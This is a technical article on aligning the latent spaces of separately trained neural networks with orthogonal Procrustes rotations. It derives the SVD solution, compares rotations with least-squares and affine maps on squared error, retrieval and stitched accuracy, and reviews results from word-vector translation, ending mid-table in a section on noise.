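# Aligning the latent spaces of independently trained models with orthogonal Procrustes maps

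## What does it mean to translate between two models with a rotation?

Each layer of a neural network represents an input, such as a picture or a sentence, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector space containing these representations is the layer's latent space. Two separately trained networks generally put the same input at unrelated places in their latent spaces, even when they learned from the same data. Translating between them means finding a single formula that takes the first network's vector for any input and approximates the second network's vector for it as closely as possible.

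A rotation is one of the simplest such formulas. It turns the whole cloud of vectors about the origin and, as this field uses the term, may also mirror it. All lengths and angles stay the same. Mathematicians call such a map orthogonal. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation that minimizes the total squared distance between paired points in two sets. Where a rotation works well, engineers can connect parts of different models without retraining them. A good fit is also evidence that the two models arranged their inputs in much the same shape.

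### Encoders, decoders and coordinates

Cutting a network at any layer splits it into an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a decoder, which processes that vector. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) uses both terms this broadly. In an image classifier, the decoder may be only the last step, which turns features into class scores. In an image generator, it is the part that builds the picture, and in a language model, it is all the layers after the cut.

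A good encoder puts two photographs of cats close together and a photograph of a car far from both. The individual coordinates don't show this similarity by themselves. Maiorca imagines one model that places a fluffy Persian cat at coordinates beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 and another that places it at coordinates beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Nobody could tell from these numbers that both models group cats together.

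An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short vector and then rebuilds the input from it. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one several times from scratch on pictures of handwritten digits. It compressed each picture to two numbers, so its latent space can be plotted on a page. The distances between the digits were roughly the same each time, but the coordinates differed, as if someone had turned or flipped the page between runs.

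A rotation changes a vector's absolute coordinates, which are the actual numbers in it, but preserves its relations to other vectors, which are its distances and angles to them. If the rows of a matrix X are the vectors of n inputs, then XXᵀ is the table of all dot products between inputs. A rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so the table after rotation is (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Lengths, distances and angles all follow from dot products, so they are the same for every rotated copy of the vectors and can't be used to tell the copies apart. A decoder's weights multiply the individual coordinates, so rotating its input can change its output.

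### Why separate training leaves the coordinates open

Part of the reason is that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Suppose a layer produces the vector x and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, (xA)(A⁻¹W) = xW. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the next layer can therefore completely undo the effect of replacing x with xA. If the layer that produces x is purely linear, it can absorb A into its own weights, and the network's output stays the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this among the symmetries of common network components.

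Most networks, however, apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and then far fewer changes cancel. One can still reorder the neurons of a layer if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. With some functions, including the widely used ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change allows an arbitrary rotation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both cases.

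The case for rotations rests instead on how training begins. Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random, often from a normal distribution that favours no direction. Kornblith and colleagues argue that, from such a start, applying a fixed rotation to all activations does not change the distribution of training runs, so the orientation is a matter of chance. Stretching the activations does change that distribution, because gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights step by step) learns faster along directions in which the data vary more. On this argument, two runs should tend to produce clouds with similar spreads but different orientations.

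This argument makes a rotation a sensible first guess, but it does not prove that trained networks are related by one. It gives little reason to expect a rotation between models with different architectures or different training data. It is also weaker when a network has a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the network processes differently from other directions.

### Anchors and the classes of map

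Fitting a map requires anchors, which are inputs whose vectors are known in both spaces. Each anchor goes through both encoders, and its two vectors become matching rows of two matrices, X for the source model and Y for the target model. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) also allows pairs of different inputs with a shared meaning, such as a picture and its caption, and calls these parallel anchors. If one space has fewer dimensions than the other, *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) pads the shorter vectors with zeros.

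Moschella and colleagues avoid the need for a map by replacing each vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors (the cosines of the angles between the vector and each anchor). If the angles agree across the two models, the lists are nearly the same in both. This method requires training a decoder to take these lists as input, whereas translation keeps the existing decoder.

Fitting then means choosing, from some class of maps T, the one with the smallest sum of squared distances ‖T(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² over the anchors. For rotations a closed-form solution exists. The classes that matter here run from the strictest to the loosest:

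| Map | Formula for a row vector x | What it may change | What it must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | Nothing | Everything, absolute coordinates included |
| Rotation | xR, with RᵀR = I | The orientation of the cloud, including a mirror image | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Rotation with one overall scale | c·xR, with c > 0 | Orientation and overall size | Angles, and the ratio of any two distances |
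| Linear | xW, for any matrix W | Also the shape: it can stretch some directions, shrink others, shear the cloud or flatten it | The origin, and midpoints (the midpoint of two vectors goes to the midpoint of their images) |
| Affine | xW + b | Also the position of the whole cloud | Midpoints |

Each class contains the ones above it. Every rotation is a linear map, and every linear map is an affine map with b = 0, so the best affine map can never have a larger squared error on the anchors than the best rotation. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs or other scores.

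*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), sets out a similar hierarchy and treats a constant shift as a separate class. A shift keeps the distances between vectors but changes the angles between them as measured from the origin. Many researchers centre the data before fitting by subtracting each space's mean vector. If they then rotate and add the target mean back, they have applied a shift as well as a rotation, so a full affine map adds only the freedom to stretch and shear.

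### Stitching and the three scores

Stitching uses a map T to connect the encoder of model A to the decoder of model B, so that an input x produces the output D_B(T(E_A(x))). Both the encoder and the decoder are frozen, meaning their weights don't change. Maiorca and colleagues compare the stitched model's performance with the decoder's performance on vectors from its own encoder, which serves as the ceiling, and on model A's vectors without a map, which serves as the floor.

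There are two ways to obtain the map, which Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call direct matching and task loss matching. Direct matching fits the map using only the paired vectors, as described above, and a Procrustes rotation is one example. Task loss matching trains the map through the frozen decoder until the final outputs are good. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, warn that a map trained this way can send vectors to the decoder that are quite unlike those of its own encoder and still get the right answers. Good accuracy after task loss matching is therefore poor evidence that the two latent spaces are alike.

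Three kinds of score show how well a map does, preferably on inputs that were not among the anchors.

- Squared error is the squared distance between a mapped vector and its true partner in the target space, summed or averaged over the inputs. It measures how far off the vectors are, whether or not the misses matter to anything downstream.
- Retrieval accuracy, or P@1, is the share of mapped vectors whose nearest target vector is the true partner. "Nearest" can refer to distance or, more often, to angle. Only the order of the candidates counts, and the test gets harder as the pool of candidates grows.
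- Stitched accuracy is the share of inputs for which the frozen decoder gives the correct output after the map. For a classifier, what counts is the side of the decision boundary on which each vector lands.

These can disagree. Suppose two models each represent the same five inputs as points in two dimensions. The source model's points have the same arrangement as the target model's after a quarter turn, except that the points for inputs s and t are much farther out.

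| Input | Source vector | Target vector | After the best rotation | After the least-squares map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| q | (−1, 4) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 0.44) |
| r | (1, 4) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −0.44) |
| s | (−7, 4) | (4, 3) | (4, 7) | (4, 3.08) |
| t | (7, 4) | (4, −3) | (4, −7) | (4, −3.08) |

The best rotation can only undo the quarter turn. It places p, q and r exactly but misses s and t by 4 each, for a total squared error of 32. The least-squares map, the linear map with the smallest squared error, makes the same turn and then multiplies the second coordinate by 0.44. Its total squared error is 0.64.

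The two maps rank in the opposite order on retrieval. After the rotation, every vector is nearest to its true partner by both distance and angle. Although s overshoots its target, it is still matched correctly because no other target is nearby. The least-squares map matches three of the five vectors correctly. The factor that suits s and t pulls q and r inwards, so both end up nearer to the target of p than to their own.

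Which map works better with a stitched decoder depends on where the decoder's decision boundary is. For example, suppose a classifier separates two classes by the second coordinate, and we count how often it gives a mapped vector the same label as the true target vector. With the boundary at 0.5, the rotation scores five out of five and the least-squares map scores four, because it maps q to a point that falls short of the boundary. With the boundary at 5, the rotation scores four because it sends s across the boundary, while the least-squares map scores five. With the boundary at 2, they tie. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that a least-squares fit doesn't take a network's decision boundaries into account, and the same is true of a fitted rotation.

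The inward pull in this example also occurs more generally. Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, prove that, on centred anchors, a least-squares map never gives the mapped vectors more spread along their widest direction than the target vectors have along theirs. The same holds for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large matrix entries. Mapped vectors therefore tend to lie closer to the origin than the targets do, and targets near the origin become the nearest neighbour of too many of them. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, offer a related explanation, in which an affine map may shrink some axes more than others to reduce the squared error and so distort the angles on which retrieval relies. A rotation preserves every angle, even when combined with one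 overall scale. In the example, scaling by about 0.69 lowers the rotation's error from 32 to about 14.6.

### The two questions

The loss from allowing only a rotation is the gap between the best rotation and the best linear or affine map on the same anchors. Because the three scores can rank these maps differently, the gap needs to be measured on each score separately, and the rotation may do better on some of them.

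It is harder to tell whether such a loss in performance shows that the decoder depends on absolute coordinates. Every decoder does in a trivial sense, because its weights multiply particular numbers, and a rotation is meant to supply the orientation those weights expect. If a decoder works better after an affine map than after a rotation, it may be sensitive to exactly where vectors lie along its own axes. Equally, the two models' representations of the same inputs may differ in their distances and angles, which no rotation could correct for any decoder.

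## How is the best rotation computed, and what can an affine map do that it cannot?

The orthogonal Procrustes problem has an exact solution, so the best rotation can be computed with a few lines of linear algebra instead of a search. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) notes that Peter Schönemann found the solution in his PhD thesis. He published it in 1966, and psychologists used it to compare the results of factor analyses. The problem is named after a robber in Greek legend who stretched his victims or cut their legs short to fit an iron bed, although a rotation preserves lengths.

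### Centring takes care of the shift

Let x̄ and ȳ be the mean rows of the anchor matrices X and Y, which have n rows each. For a map that rotates by Q and then shifts by b, the total squared error splits into two terms:

Σ‖xᵢQ + b − yᵢ‖² = Σ‖(xᵢ − x̄)Q − (yᵢ − ȳ)‖² + n‖x̄Q + b − ȳ‖²

The cross terms vanish because centred vectors sum to zero. The shift appears only in the last term, and choosing b = ȳ − x̄Q makes that term zero for any Q. The map therefore sends a new input x to (x − x̄)Q + ȳ, where Q is the best rotation between the centred anchors. Dokmanić and colleagues give this recipe, with both means computed from the anchors alone. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, notes that the quality of the fit then doesn't depend on either space's origin. Without centring, the same rotation has to turn the cloud and bring the two means close together, which can require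 different rotations.

The same argument holds when Q is any linear map, so the best affine map is the best linear map between the centred anchors, plus the same kind of shift. From here on X and Y are centred, so comparing orthogonal maps with affine maps reduces to comparing them with linear maps.

### From squared error to a singular value decomposition

Write ‖M‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and tr(M) for its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Expanding the squared error gives

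‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XQ‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY).

A rotation keeps lengths, so ‖XQ‖² = ‖X‖² and the first two terms are constants. Minimising the error therefore means maximising tr(QᵀXᵀY).

XᵀY is a d × d matrix, where d is the dimension of the spaces. Its entry in row j and column k is the sum, over all anchors, of source coordinate j times target coordinate k, so it measures how strongly the two coordinates vary together. The best rotation depends on the anchors only through this matrix.

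Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation. Here XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁, …, σ_d of Σ are the singular values, and none of them is negative. Factors can move from one end of a trace to the other, so

tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ) = tr(ZΣ) = z₁₁σ₁ + … + z_ddσ_d, where Z = VᵀQᵀU.

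As a product of orthogonal matrices, Z is orthogonal too. Each of its rows has length 1, so no entry can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives

Q = UVᵀ, with squared error ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d).

*The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) derives the same formula using Lagrange multipliers. Dokmanić and colleagues store their points as columns instead of rows, and their formula is the transpose, VUᵀ. Mixing up the two conventions applies the rotation backwards.

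The solution is unique if no singular value of XᵀY is zero. A zero singular value means that the anchors do not determine how to match some direction, which always happens when they do not span the space. The solution may also include a mirror reflection. Removing the reflection requires flipping the direction with the smallest singular value, which adds four times that value to the squared error. There is no reason to do this when aligning latent spaces, because reflections preserve distances and angles.

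The best rotation is quick to compute. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) puts the work at on the order of nd² operations to form XᵀY and d³ to decompose it. *Computing the Polar Decomposition* (Higham, 1986) gives an alternative that needs only matrix inversion and addition. It starts from M = XᵀY, assumed invertible, and repeatedly replaces M with the average of M and the transpose of its inverse. Each step leaves U and V unchanged and replaces every singular value σ with (σ + 1/σ)/2. For example, singular values of 4 and 2 become 2.125 and 1.25, then about 1.30 and 1.03, then about 1.03 and 1.00. As the singular values converge to 1, M converges to UVᵀ.

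### One overall scale

If one model's vectors are all larger than the other's, a single scale factor c > 0 helps. The squared error of cXQ is c²‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2c·tr(QᵀXᵀY), and the same Q = UVᵀ minimises it for every positive c. Minimising over c as well gives

c = (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / ‖X‖², with squared error ‖Y‖² − (σ₁ + … + σ_d)² / ‖X‖².

Crosilla attributes this extension to a 1970 paper by Schönemann and Carroll. Mapping the smaller cloud onto the larger one now leaves a larger error than the reverse. Dividing the error by ‖Y‖² gives a score between 0 and 1 that is the same in both directions.

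A plain rotation needs no such correction, because its inverse is Qᵀ, which maps in the opposite direction with the same squared error. Linear regression lacks this symmetry, because regressing Y on X and X on Y generally gives maps that are not inverses of each other. Williams and colleagues show that the square root of the rotation's error is a proper distance between sets of representations. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so if models A and B are close up to rotation, and so are B and C, then A and C cannot be far apart.

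### Spaces of unequal dimension

If the source space has fewer dimensions than the target, appending zeros to the source vectors lets a square rotation act on them. Only the first d rows of the rotation affect the result, where d is the source dimension. These rows form a semi-orthogonal matrix R, with RRᵀ = I, which maps the source vectors into the larger space without changing any length or angle. The same derivation gives R = UVᵀ, with U and V now taken from the singular value decomposition of a rectangular XᵀY.

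A map from a larger space to a smaller one must drop some directions, so the length of the mapped source now depends on the map. Padding the target with zeros still gives the answer UVᵀ, but the error it minimises includes the source variance that the map sends into the padded coordinates. Minimising only the error in the real target coordinates may be preferable, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Orthogonal Procrustes problem*, that version has no known closed form. Williams and colleagues also mention reducing both spaces to a common dimension before fitting, using principal component analysis (which keeps the directions of greatest variance).

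### Equal inner products leave only a rotation

A rotation does not change the table XXᵀ of dot products between inputs. Conversely, if two sets of n vectors in d dimensions have the same table, so that XXᵀ = YYᵀ, then Y = XQ for some rotation Q.

To prove it, take any combination a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ of the source vectors and map it to the same combination of the target vectors, a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ. The squared length of each combination is the sum over all i and j of aᵢaⱼ times the (i, j) entry of its table of inner products. The tables are equal, so the lengths are equal.

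This makes the rule consistent. If two combinations produce the same source vector, their difference has length zero in the source space and therefore in the target space, so they produce the same target vector. The rule is also linear and keeps all lengths. It therefore keeps dot products, because u·v = (‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2. If the source vectors span the whole space, the rule is the required rotation. If they span only r dimensions, so do the target vectors, and any rotation between the two leftover spaces, each with d − r dimensions, completes Q.

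*Topics on mathematical crystallography* (2014) proves the lemma for spanning sets by working with a basis, and *Convex ordering for stochastic Volterra equations and their Euler schemes* (2022) states it for matrices of any rank. For centred vectors, the pairwise distances determine the dot products. So if every distance between the anchors is the same in two models, the two sets of anchors differ by a rotation and a shift. If the best rotation leaves any error on the centred anchors, at least one distance must differ between the models.

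How large is the disagreement when the error is small but not zero? Yin, Sachidananda and Prabhakar (2018), in *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation*, give an answer for matrices whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In that case

‖XQ − Y‖ ≤ ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ ≤ √2·‖XQ − Y‖,

where Q is the best rotation. Some assumption of this kind is necessary: doubling all the vectors doubles the rotation's error but quadruples the difference between the tables. Yin and colleagues tested the bound on word vectors trained on Google Books text from different years between 1900 and 2000, scaled to a common size. Across all pairs of years, the ratio of the rotation's error to the difference between the tables ranged from 0.774 to 0.855. The theory allows 0.707 to 1. For these vectors, then, measuring how badly a rotation fits and measuring how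 much the dot products differ amount to nearly the same thing.

### How far the linear map gets ahead

If the anchors span the source space, the least-squares map is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Csiszárik and colleagues write it as X†Y, where X† is the pseudoinverse, which also covers anchors that do not span the space. The defining condition for W is Xᵀ(XW − Y) = 0, which means that the residual has no linear relationship with any source coordinate. If one remained, adjusting W could lower the error further.

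The rotation's residual is the sum of two parts, XQ − Y = X(Q − W) + (XW − Y). When one squares it, the cross term is twice tr((Q − W)ᵀXᵀ(XW − Y)), which is zero by the property just stated. What remains is a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

‖XQ − Y‖² − ‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X(Q − W)‖²

On the anchors, the squared errors of the two maps therefore differ by exactly the squared distance between their outputs. In the earlier example with inputs p to t, the squared distances sum to 31.36, which equals the gap in error, 32 − 0.64. The identity may not hold on new inputs, because the residual of W can be related to the source coordinates there.

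The polar decomposition separates this extra freedom from the rotation by writing any square matrix as W = RS, where R is orthogonal and S is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. *What is the Polar Decomposition?* (2020) compares this to writing a complex number as a size times a direction. For a row vector, xW = (xR)S, so the map first rotates x and then stretches the result along a set of perpendicular axes. A stretch factor below 1 shrinks the space along its axis, and a factor of 0 flattens it. Even a shear, which slants a square into a parallelogram, is a rotation followed by such a stretch.

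If all the stretch factors equal 1, W is itself a rotation and the gap is zero. Conversely, if the gap is zero and the anchors span the space, W must equal Q. The linear map thus beats the rotation on the anchors only when it stretches, and the best rotation can't do worse than R. This limits the gap:

‖X(Q − W)‖² ≤ ‖XR − XRS‖²

The right-hand side is the squared distance the stretch moves the rotated anchors. The two sides are equal when the anchors vary equally in all directions, so that XᵀX = kI for some number k. Then Q = R and, by a result in Higham's paper, the gap is k times the sum of (sᵢ − 1)² over the stretch factors sᵢ.

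Q and R can differ considerably when the anchors are unevenly spread. For example, the shear that sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and leaves (0, 1) in place has a polar factor R that rotates by about 27°. If the anchors have 100 times as much variance along the first axis as along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the best rotation Q turns by almost 45°. This is because the fit depends mostly on the axis along which the anchors vary most, and the shear turns that axis by 45°.

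A stretch can correct a real difference between two models. For example, one may spread its inputs widely along a direction in which the other spreads them only slightly. If the source has a direction with no counterpart in the target, a linear map can flatten it, whereas a rotation has to put its variance somewhere in the target space. Noisy data can also produce stretch factors below 1, so such factors don't prove that the models differ in shape.

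Whitening is a preprocessing step that rescales a cloud of vectors so that it has the same variance in every direction. Williams and colleagues show that if two clouds are related by an invertible affine map, a rotation can match them once both are whitened. Whitening, rotating and then restoring the target's original spread is an affine map, so it can stretch the vectors even though the fitted part is a rotation.

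### A worked example

Four anchors in two dimensions are enough to show all of this. The source vectors lie on a circle, and the target vectors lie on an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide. Both sets already have mean zero.

| Source | Target | After the best rotation | After rotation and scale | After the least-squares map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
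| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −2) |
| (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Total squared error | | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0). In its singular value decomposition, U is the identity, the singular values are 4 and 2, and Vᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). So Q = UVᵀ is a quarter turn. Since ‖X‖² = 4 and ‖Y‖² = 10, the formula gives a squared error of 4 + 10 − 2(4 + 2) = 2, as in the table. Adding the best overall scale, 6/4 = 1.5, lowers the squared error to 10 − 36/4 = 1.

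Here XᵀX is twice the identity, so W is half of XᵀY, with rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). W makes the same quarter turn and then doubles the second coordinate. Its stretch factors are 1 and 2, and the gap is 2 × [(1 − 1)² + (2 − 1)²] = 2. By the lemma, no rotation could match W, because the first and third source vectors are as far apart as the second and fourth, but the first and third target vectors are twice as far apart as the second and fourth. Adding an overall scale to the rotation doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio of the two distances unchanged.

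Here too, the practical effect of the gap depends on the decoder. A decoder that compares only directions makes no error on these anchors under any of the three maps, because every mapped vector points in the same direction as its target. A decoder that fires when the second coordinate exceeds 1.2 should fire only for the target (0, 2). It does not fire after the plain rotation, which gives (0, 1), but it works correctly after the rotation with a scale of 1.5 and after the least-squares map. However, the scale causes an error in a decoder that fires when the first coordinate exceeds 1.2. That decoder should never fire on these inputs, but it does for (1.5, 0).

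The decoder that compares directions does well here partly because all four anchors lie along the axes of the stretch. The rotation sends a new source vector at (1, 1) to (−1, 1), while the least-squares map sends it to (−1, 2), which points about 18° away. If the linear relationship also holds for new inputs, the rotation gets some of their directions wrong.

In practice, decoders can tolerate some alignment error. In stitching experiments on convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, Csiszárik and colleagues found that a Procrustes rotation gave the same accuracy as the least-squares map on later layers. Any advantage the least-squares map had in squared error did not improve accuracy on those layers.

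The threshold decoders fail because they are frozen. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) consider linear decoders fitted afresh to each set of vectors, with an intercept and a penalty on large weights. Rotating or shifting the vectors doesn't affect the accuracy of such a decoder, because refitting rotates the weights and adjusts the intercept to match. Stretching the vectors can affect it, because reading information from a shrunken direction takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Harvey and colleagues also prove that if two sets of representations are close after the best rotation, their optimal linear decoders give similar outputs on average over many tasks. However, similar outputs do not guarantee that a rotation fits well.

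### Free parameters and unstable fits

A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, one for each plane spanned by two coordinate axes. An affine map has d² + d, one for each matrix entry and one for each coordinate of the shift. For d = 512, the rotation has 130,816 parameters and the affine map has 262,656. If the rotation also includes a shift, the affine map has d(d + 1)/2 more parameters, which are those of the symmetric stretch S.

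Although a linear map has only about twice the freedom of a rotation, it can fit any targets when the sample is small. With d or fewer linearly independent anchors, some W satisfies XW = Y exactly for any Y, even if the rows of Y have been shuffled so that none matches its partner in X. A perfect fit on so few anchors is therefore not evidence that the two models are similar. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result for similarity scores. A score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent.

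Noise causes trouble even with somewhat more than d anchors. Suppose the true relationship is Y = XW₀ + E, where E is random noise with variance σ² in each target coordinate. Substituting this into the formula for W gives

W − W₀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE.

If the anchors barely vary along some direction of the source space, the inverse is very large along that direction and multiplies the noise. A new input with a normal-sized component in that direction then lands far from its target. Such a direction almost always exists when there are only slightly more than d random anchors. Yin and colleagues quote a theorem that, for large samples of independent coordinates with variance 1, the smallest variance of the anchors in any direction approaches (1 − √(d/n))². This is 0.25 with n = 4d anchors but only about 0.002 with n = 1.1d.

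*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the resulting error in an idealised model where the inputs vary equally in all directions. With n anchors, d dimensions and noise variance σ², noise in the fit adds an expected squared error of σ²d/(n − d) per target coordinate on new inputs. This extra error is about a ninth of the noise variance with ten anchors per dimension, equal to it with two, and ten times as large with 1.1.

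With fewer than d anchors, many matrices fit perfectly, and the pseudoinverse picks the one with the smallest entries. As the number of anchors n drops further below d, the error on new inputs can fall again, because an exact fit generally needs smaller coefficients when they are spread over more dimensions. This pattern is called double descent, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives it for ordinary linear regression. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) simulates a regression with 512 input dimensions and almost no penalty, and finds a sharp peak in the error on new data at exactly 512 samples. Increasing the number of anchors from well below d to about d can therefore make an unregularised linear map worse.

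Ridge regression reduces the peak by adding a positive number λ to every diagonal entry of XᵀX before inverting it. No direction then has near-zero variance in the formula, so the inverse doesn't become very large. But adding λ also shrinks the fitted map along directions that were already well estimated from the anchors.

A rotation instead avoids the blow-up by never inverting XᵀX and by replacing every singular value of XᵀY with 1. A mapped vector keeps its length, so its distance from its target can't exceed the sum of their lengths, measured from the means. The fitted rotation can still send vectors in the wrong direction. Higham bounds how much the orthogonal factor of a matrix can change when the matrix changes slightly, and the bound grows as the matrix approaches singularity. The rotation may therefore badly match directions in which the anchors hardly vary, or hardly vary together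 across the two models.

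## Why did word-vector translation settle on rotations?

Word-vector translation was the first large test of rotations against free linear maps. A word-vector model assigns each word a vector, learned by predicting words from their neighbours in text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "school" and "university", end up close together. If the words of two languages relate to one another in similar ways, a map fitted on a few thousand anchor pairs from a bilingual dictionary should also translate words outside that list. The usual score is P@1, with the nearest word chosen by the angle between vectors.

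### From a free linear map to a rotation

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the English and Spanish vectors for numbers and animals formed similar patterns after they rotated the plots by hand. They described the relation as a rotation and scaling, but fitted an unrestricted matrix by least squares. They fitted it on the 5,000 most frequent source words, paired with translations from Google Translate, and tested it on the next 1,000. The top-ranked translation was correct (P@1) for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech, compared with 13% and 5% when matching words by spelling. Training the vectors on several billion words of news raised the Spanish score to 53%. These scores underestimate accuracy because synonyms counted as errors.

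In *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) objected that this procedure fits the map by squared distance but looks up translations by angle. They gave every word vector length 1 during training and required the map to preserve lengths, which makes it a rotation. They used 6,000 English–Spanish word pairs, holding out each tenth in turn for testing and fitting the map on the rest. With 300 dimensions in both languages, P@1 was 30.4% for the linear map and 39.0% for the rotation. With 700 dimensions, the linear map fell to 20.7% and the rotation rose to 41.0%.

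Overfitting explains part of that fall. The previous section's formula for an idealised regression gives the error added by fitting a map to 5,400 anchors as about 6% of the noise variance in 300 dimensions and 15% in 700. But Xing and colleagues changed both the vectors and the map, so their results don't show how much the constraint contributed.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016) tested the two changes separately in *Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance*. They fitted both kinds of map to 300-dimensional vectors for the same 5,000 English–Italian word pairs and tested them on 1,500 other words.

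| Preparation of the vectors | P@1, linear map | P@1, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.93% | 36.73% |
| Scaled to length 1 | 33.80% | 36.87% |
| Scaled to length 1, then centred | 38.47% | 39.27% |

The rotation does best in every row, but its margin after centring is only 0.8 points, or 12 of the 1,500 test words. The centred row comes closest to comparing a rotation with an affine map, because centring supplies the shift. Centring adds 4.7 points to the linear map's score and 2.4 to the rotation's, more than the orthogonality constraint adds.

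The constraint also preserved the English vectors' accuracy on analogies. Artetxe and colleagues tested the mapped vectors on questions such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". The original vectors got 76.66% right. The linear map without preparation lowered this to 73.80%, while the rotation left it unchanged because it keeps all angles.

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) report some of the larger gains in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*. On the same English–Italian data, the rotation raised P@1 from 33.8% to 36.9% into Italian and from 24.9% to 32.2% into English. They also represented each sentence by the normalised sum of its word vectors and searched for its translation among 200,000 candidates. When both maps were fitted on the word dictionary, the least-squares map found 10.5% of the Italian translations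 and the rotation found 26.8%.

Smith and colleagues then replaced the dictionary with 47,074 strings that occur in both languages, such as "London" and "DNA". When translating into Italian, least squares dropped to 1.0%, while their own method reached 39.9%. Their method included two refinements besides the rotation, but with the proper dictionary these had added only about six points. Overfitting is unlikely to have caused the drop in least squares, given so many anchors. Robustness to a poor dictionary is not unique to rotations, however, since canonical correlation analysis, which whitens both spaces before rotating them, still scored 29.1%.

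Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, also used rotations to find anchors without a dictionary. They trained a map against a second network, which was trained to distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors. Keeping the map close to orthogonal made this training more stable. They then took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as anchors and fitted a Procrustes rotation to them.

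### What noise does to a least-squares map

A simple model shows how noise alone can give the rotation a larger squared error but better retrieval, as in the earlier example with inputs p to t. Suppose both spaces are noisy copies of one signal Z:

X = Z + e and Y = ZQ + e′,

where Q is a rotation. Everything has mean zero, and the noise terms e and e′ are independent of the signal and of each other, with variance s in every direction. Choose the axes so that the signal's coordinates are uncorrelated, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of their variances, all of them positive. As the number of anchors n grows,

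XᵀX/n → Λ + sI and XᵀY/n → ΛQ.

The noise drops out of the second matrix because e and e′ are unrelated. ΛQ is already a singular value decomposition, with U = I, Σ = Λ and Vᵀ = Q (apart from the order of the axes), so the Procrustes solution UVᵀ is exactly Q. The least-squares map tends to

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY → (Λ + sI)⁻¹ΛQ.

It applies the right rotation, but first it multiplies the coordinate along each direction by v/(v + s), where v is the signal variance in that direction. This is ordinary regression to the mean. When a source coordinate is large, part of its size is probably noise that the target doesn't share, so the best guess for the target is smaller.

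Suppose two directions have signal variances v = 4 and v = 0.25, and both have noise variance s = 1. Each target coordinate then has variance v + s. The rotation's residual is e − e′ (turned by Q), with variance 2s in each direction. The least-squares residual has variance (v + s) − v²/(v + s).

| | Strong direction (v = 4) | Weak direction (v = 0.25) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink factor v/(v + s) | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
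| Squared error, rotation | 2.0 | 2.0 | total 4.0 |
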